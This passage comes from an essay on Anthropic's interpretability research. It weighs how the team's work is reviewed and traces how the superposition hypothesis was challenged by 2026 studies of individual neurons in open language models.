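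The argument about length is weaker than it seems, because the team mostly explains single behaviors, which doesn't require describing the whole model. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because the attribution graphs gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The team's recent work on emotions and on the thoughts a model can put into words is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. But Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of safety work and doesn't say that the older program failed.

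No reviewer could have settled this, since a paper's evidence can support its claims even if the program it belongs to leads nowhere.

### What the team has in place of reviewers

| Substitute | Documented | Only assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Named editors on many Updates; 35 people thanked for reading a draft of the Biology report | That a colleague can stop a report, or ever has |
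| Outside comments | Comments printed with two reports from 2022; the 2026 exchange with Dehaene and Naccache | That the team invites its severest critics |
| Replication on open models | Shared software and the joint replications of 2025 | That Claude works the same way |
| Public criticism | Detailed critiques of several reports | That the team responds to them |

Internal review is the hardest substitute to judge, because Anthropic publishes neither colleagues' objections nor the changes they led to. Colleagues know the methods and can look at the code, which outside reviewers usually can't, but they share the team's assumptions.

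Outside comments were most valuable for *Toy Models*, whose experiments the commenters could rebuild.

Posting work in public leads to improvements. The Jacobian lens, from the workspace report of July 2026, gives equal weight to every position in a text. A post on LessWrong then introduced the R-lens, which uses a different calculation to make the lens more faithful in a model's early layers. By October, Anthropic had published a further version, from a Fellows project, that uses this calculation and also discards groups of activity that give poor readings. But this repaired a method that everyone involved wanted to use, which is different from responding to criticism of a basic assumption.

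Hewitt (2026), of Columbia University, tested one such assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Olah had proposed in a July 2024 note that a model combines features by adding them and represents a feature's intensity by its size. Hewitt trained a single steering vector v that made a model do four different tasks depending on how strongly it was added. If size represented intensity, adding more of v should have produced more of the same behavior. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model toward one task, but adding both steered it toward an unrelated third task.

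Hewitt searched for vectors like these, so they show that a model can respond this way, not that its own features normally do. Hewitt grants that simple steering often works, and advises researchers to test every intervention thoroughly instead of relying on the hypothesis. The experiments used common language models, so an outsider could have run them at any time after Olah's note, but more than two years passed before Hewitt published them.

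### The claims about superposition

Superposition is the most important assumption that outsiders have challenged so far. Neurons could respond to unrelated things even without superposition, if a network had no more features than neurons but represented each feature as a pattern across several neurons.

In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues introduced the idea in Distill with a circuit from the image-recognition network InceptionV1. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They inferred that the network was storing the car feature where it had room, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata said this was the only such circuit they showed, and reported never seeing another.

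Elhage and colleagues claimed less in 2022, leaving open whether large networks use superposition as tiny ones do. The evidence from language models was mostly that their neurons seemed hard to interpret. When the team rated the neurons of its one-layer model in 2023 on a scale up to 14, the median score was 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

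In a note Anthropic published in 2024, Olah wrote that a year earlier superposition would have topped a list of the field's open problems. The team still called it a hypothesis but was designing its tools on the assumption that it was true.

### Three studies of neurons from late 2026

In many current language models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two weighted sums of the numbers coming in, and SiLU is a function that stays close to zero when g is well below zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a list of numbers that stays the same whatever the text. Since u can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the model in two opposite directions, which Cammarata calls its poles.

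Cammarata first retrained InceptionV1, in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. With ordinary improvements to the design, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. One might respond to cars in general, and in a larger network it would split into neurons for particular kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room, which predicts that the smallest versions would be the most confusing.

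The famous examples also turned out to have simpler explanations. No later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons in the 2020 circuit, so the network can't have been storing information about the car there for later use. A well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

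Cammarata found that neurons in language models often take on new jobs by association. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from an audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, in which about another 7% of poles had two related jobs and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the 90% figure, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

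Other researchers were less impressed, according to the same news summary. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Nanda didn't think the work changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far.

Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. The researchers, who included Cammarata, examined the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what activates each neuron and what later neurons do with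 its output. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were useful. An AI judge given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time, though random text is an easy comparison. When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

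Within three weeks, outsiders had questioned how far the study's numbers apply. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test of 23 open models that measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
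| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose twentyfold, to about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. That is far too many for a person to read to explain one word, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out an expert that the model uses on every token, and including it raises the figure to about 18%.

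In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), asked what texts the results came from. Interpretability has to work where models behave unexpectedly, so the writer wanted to see the neurons tested on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn on the spot.

The third study, published by Shone and Dunlap on November 23, came from Anthropic's own Fellows Program and looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B is active both in a question about a password-cracking program and in one about a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated topics, and an automatic description based on its activity doesn't mention the name.

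Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples. Their main advantage is that researchers can use them without training anything.

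The studies contradict the older view on different points. Cammarata rejects superposition as the reason neurons looked confusing. Tigges and colleagues reject the idea that neurons are too complicated to study directly. Shone and Dunlap dispute only that a neuron often passes on unrelated concepts, not that it responds to unrelated inputs.

None of them shows that superposition never happens. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like it probably occurs in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in the neurons. If so, the team's 2023 study is more open to criticism than the Sonnet report, because its autoencoders were trained on neurons and Sonnet's on the residual stream.

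### How the correction came about

One of the people who proposed the reading of the 2020 circuit withdrew it about six and a half years later. The broader view that neurons are a poor unit to study did not last as long. According to inneratom-ai, the research lab Transluce showed in November 2025, about two years after the Anthropic team's first large autoencoder study, that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

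The tests on 23 models appeared 18 days after Goodfire's study challenged the old evidence, far sooner than a conference would have reached a decision. This was possible because Goodfire had used an open model and a rule that others could copy. It had taken longer for anyone to doubt the old evidence enough to re-examine it.

The people who made the correction had interests of their own. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Shone and Dunlap had, if anything, the opposite incentive, and their support for neurons appeared on Anthropic's blog. They read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which the team had published only that July, so they couldn't have done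 the study in this form much earlier.

Peer review might have helped in 2020. The article showed only one such circuit, and a careful reviewer could have noticed this and asked for another. Cammarata knows of no published second example, so the request might have changed how people read the first. No reviewer would have done the much bigger job of finding out why InceptionV1's neurons looked confusing, which involved retraining the network. Reviewers would have had less to catch in 2022, because *Toy Models* made firm claims only about toy networks.

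By 2023, many reviewers probably believed in superposition. Cunningham's independent paper on sparse autoencoders, which started from the same hypothesis, passed peer review and appeared in 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. But some researchers had kept studying neurons. Tigges and colleagues list such studies from 2021 onward, and several of the early ones came from natural language processing, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a separate community. A reviewer from that community might well have asked the team to compare its features with what neurons add to the output. The team could also have asked one of those researchers to comment on the 2023 report, much as it asked two neuroscientists to comment on the workspace report in 2026.
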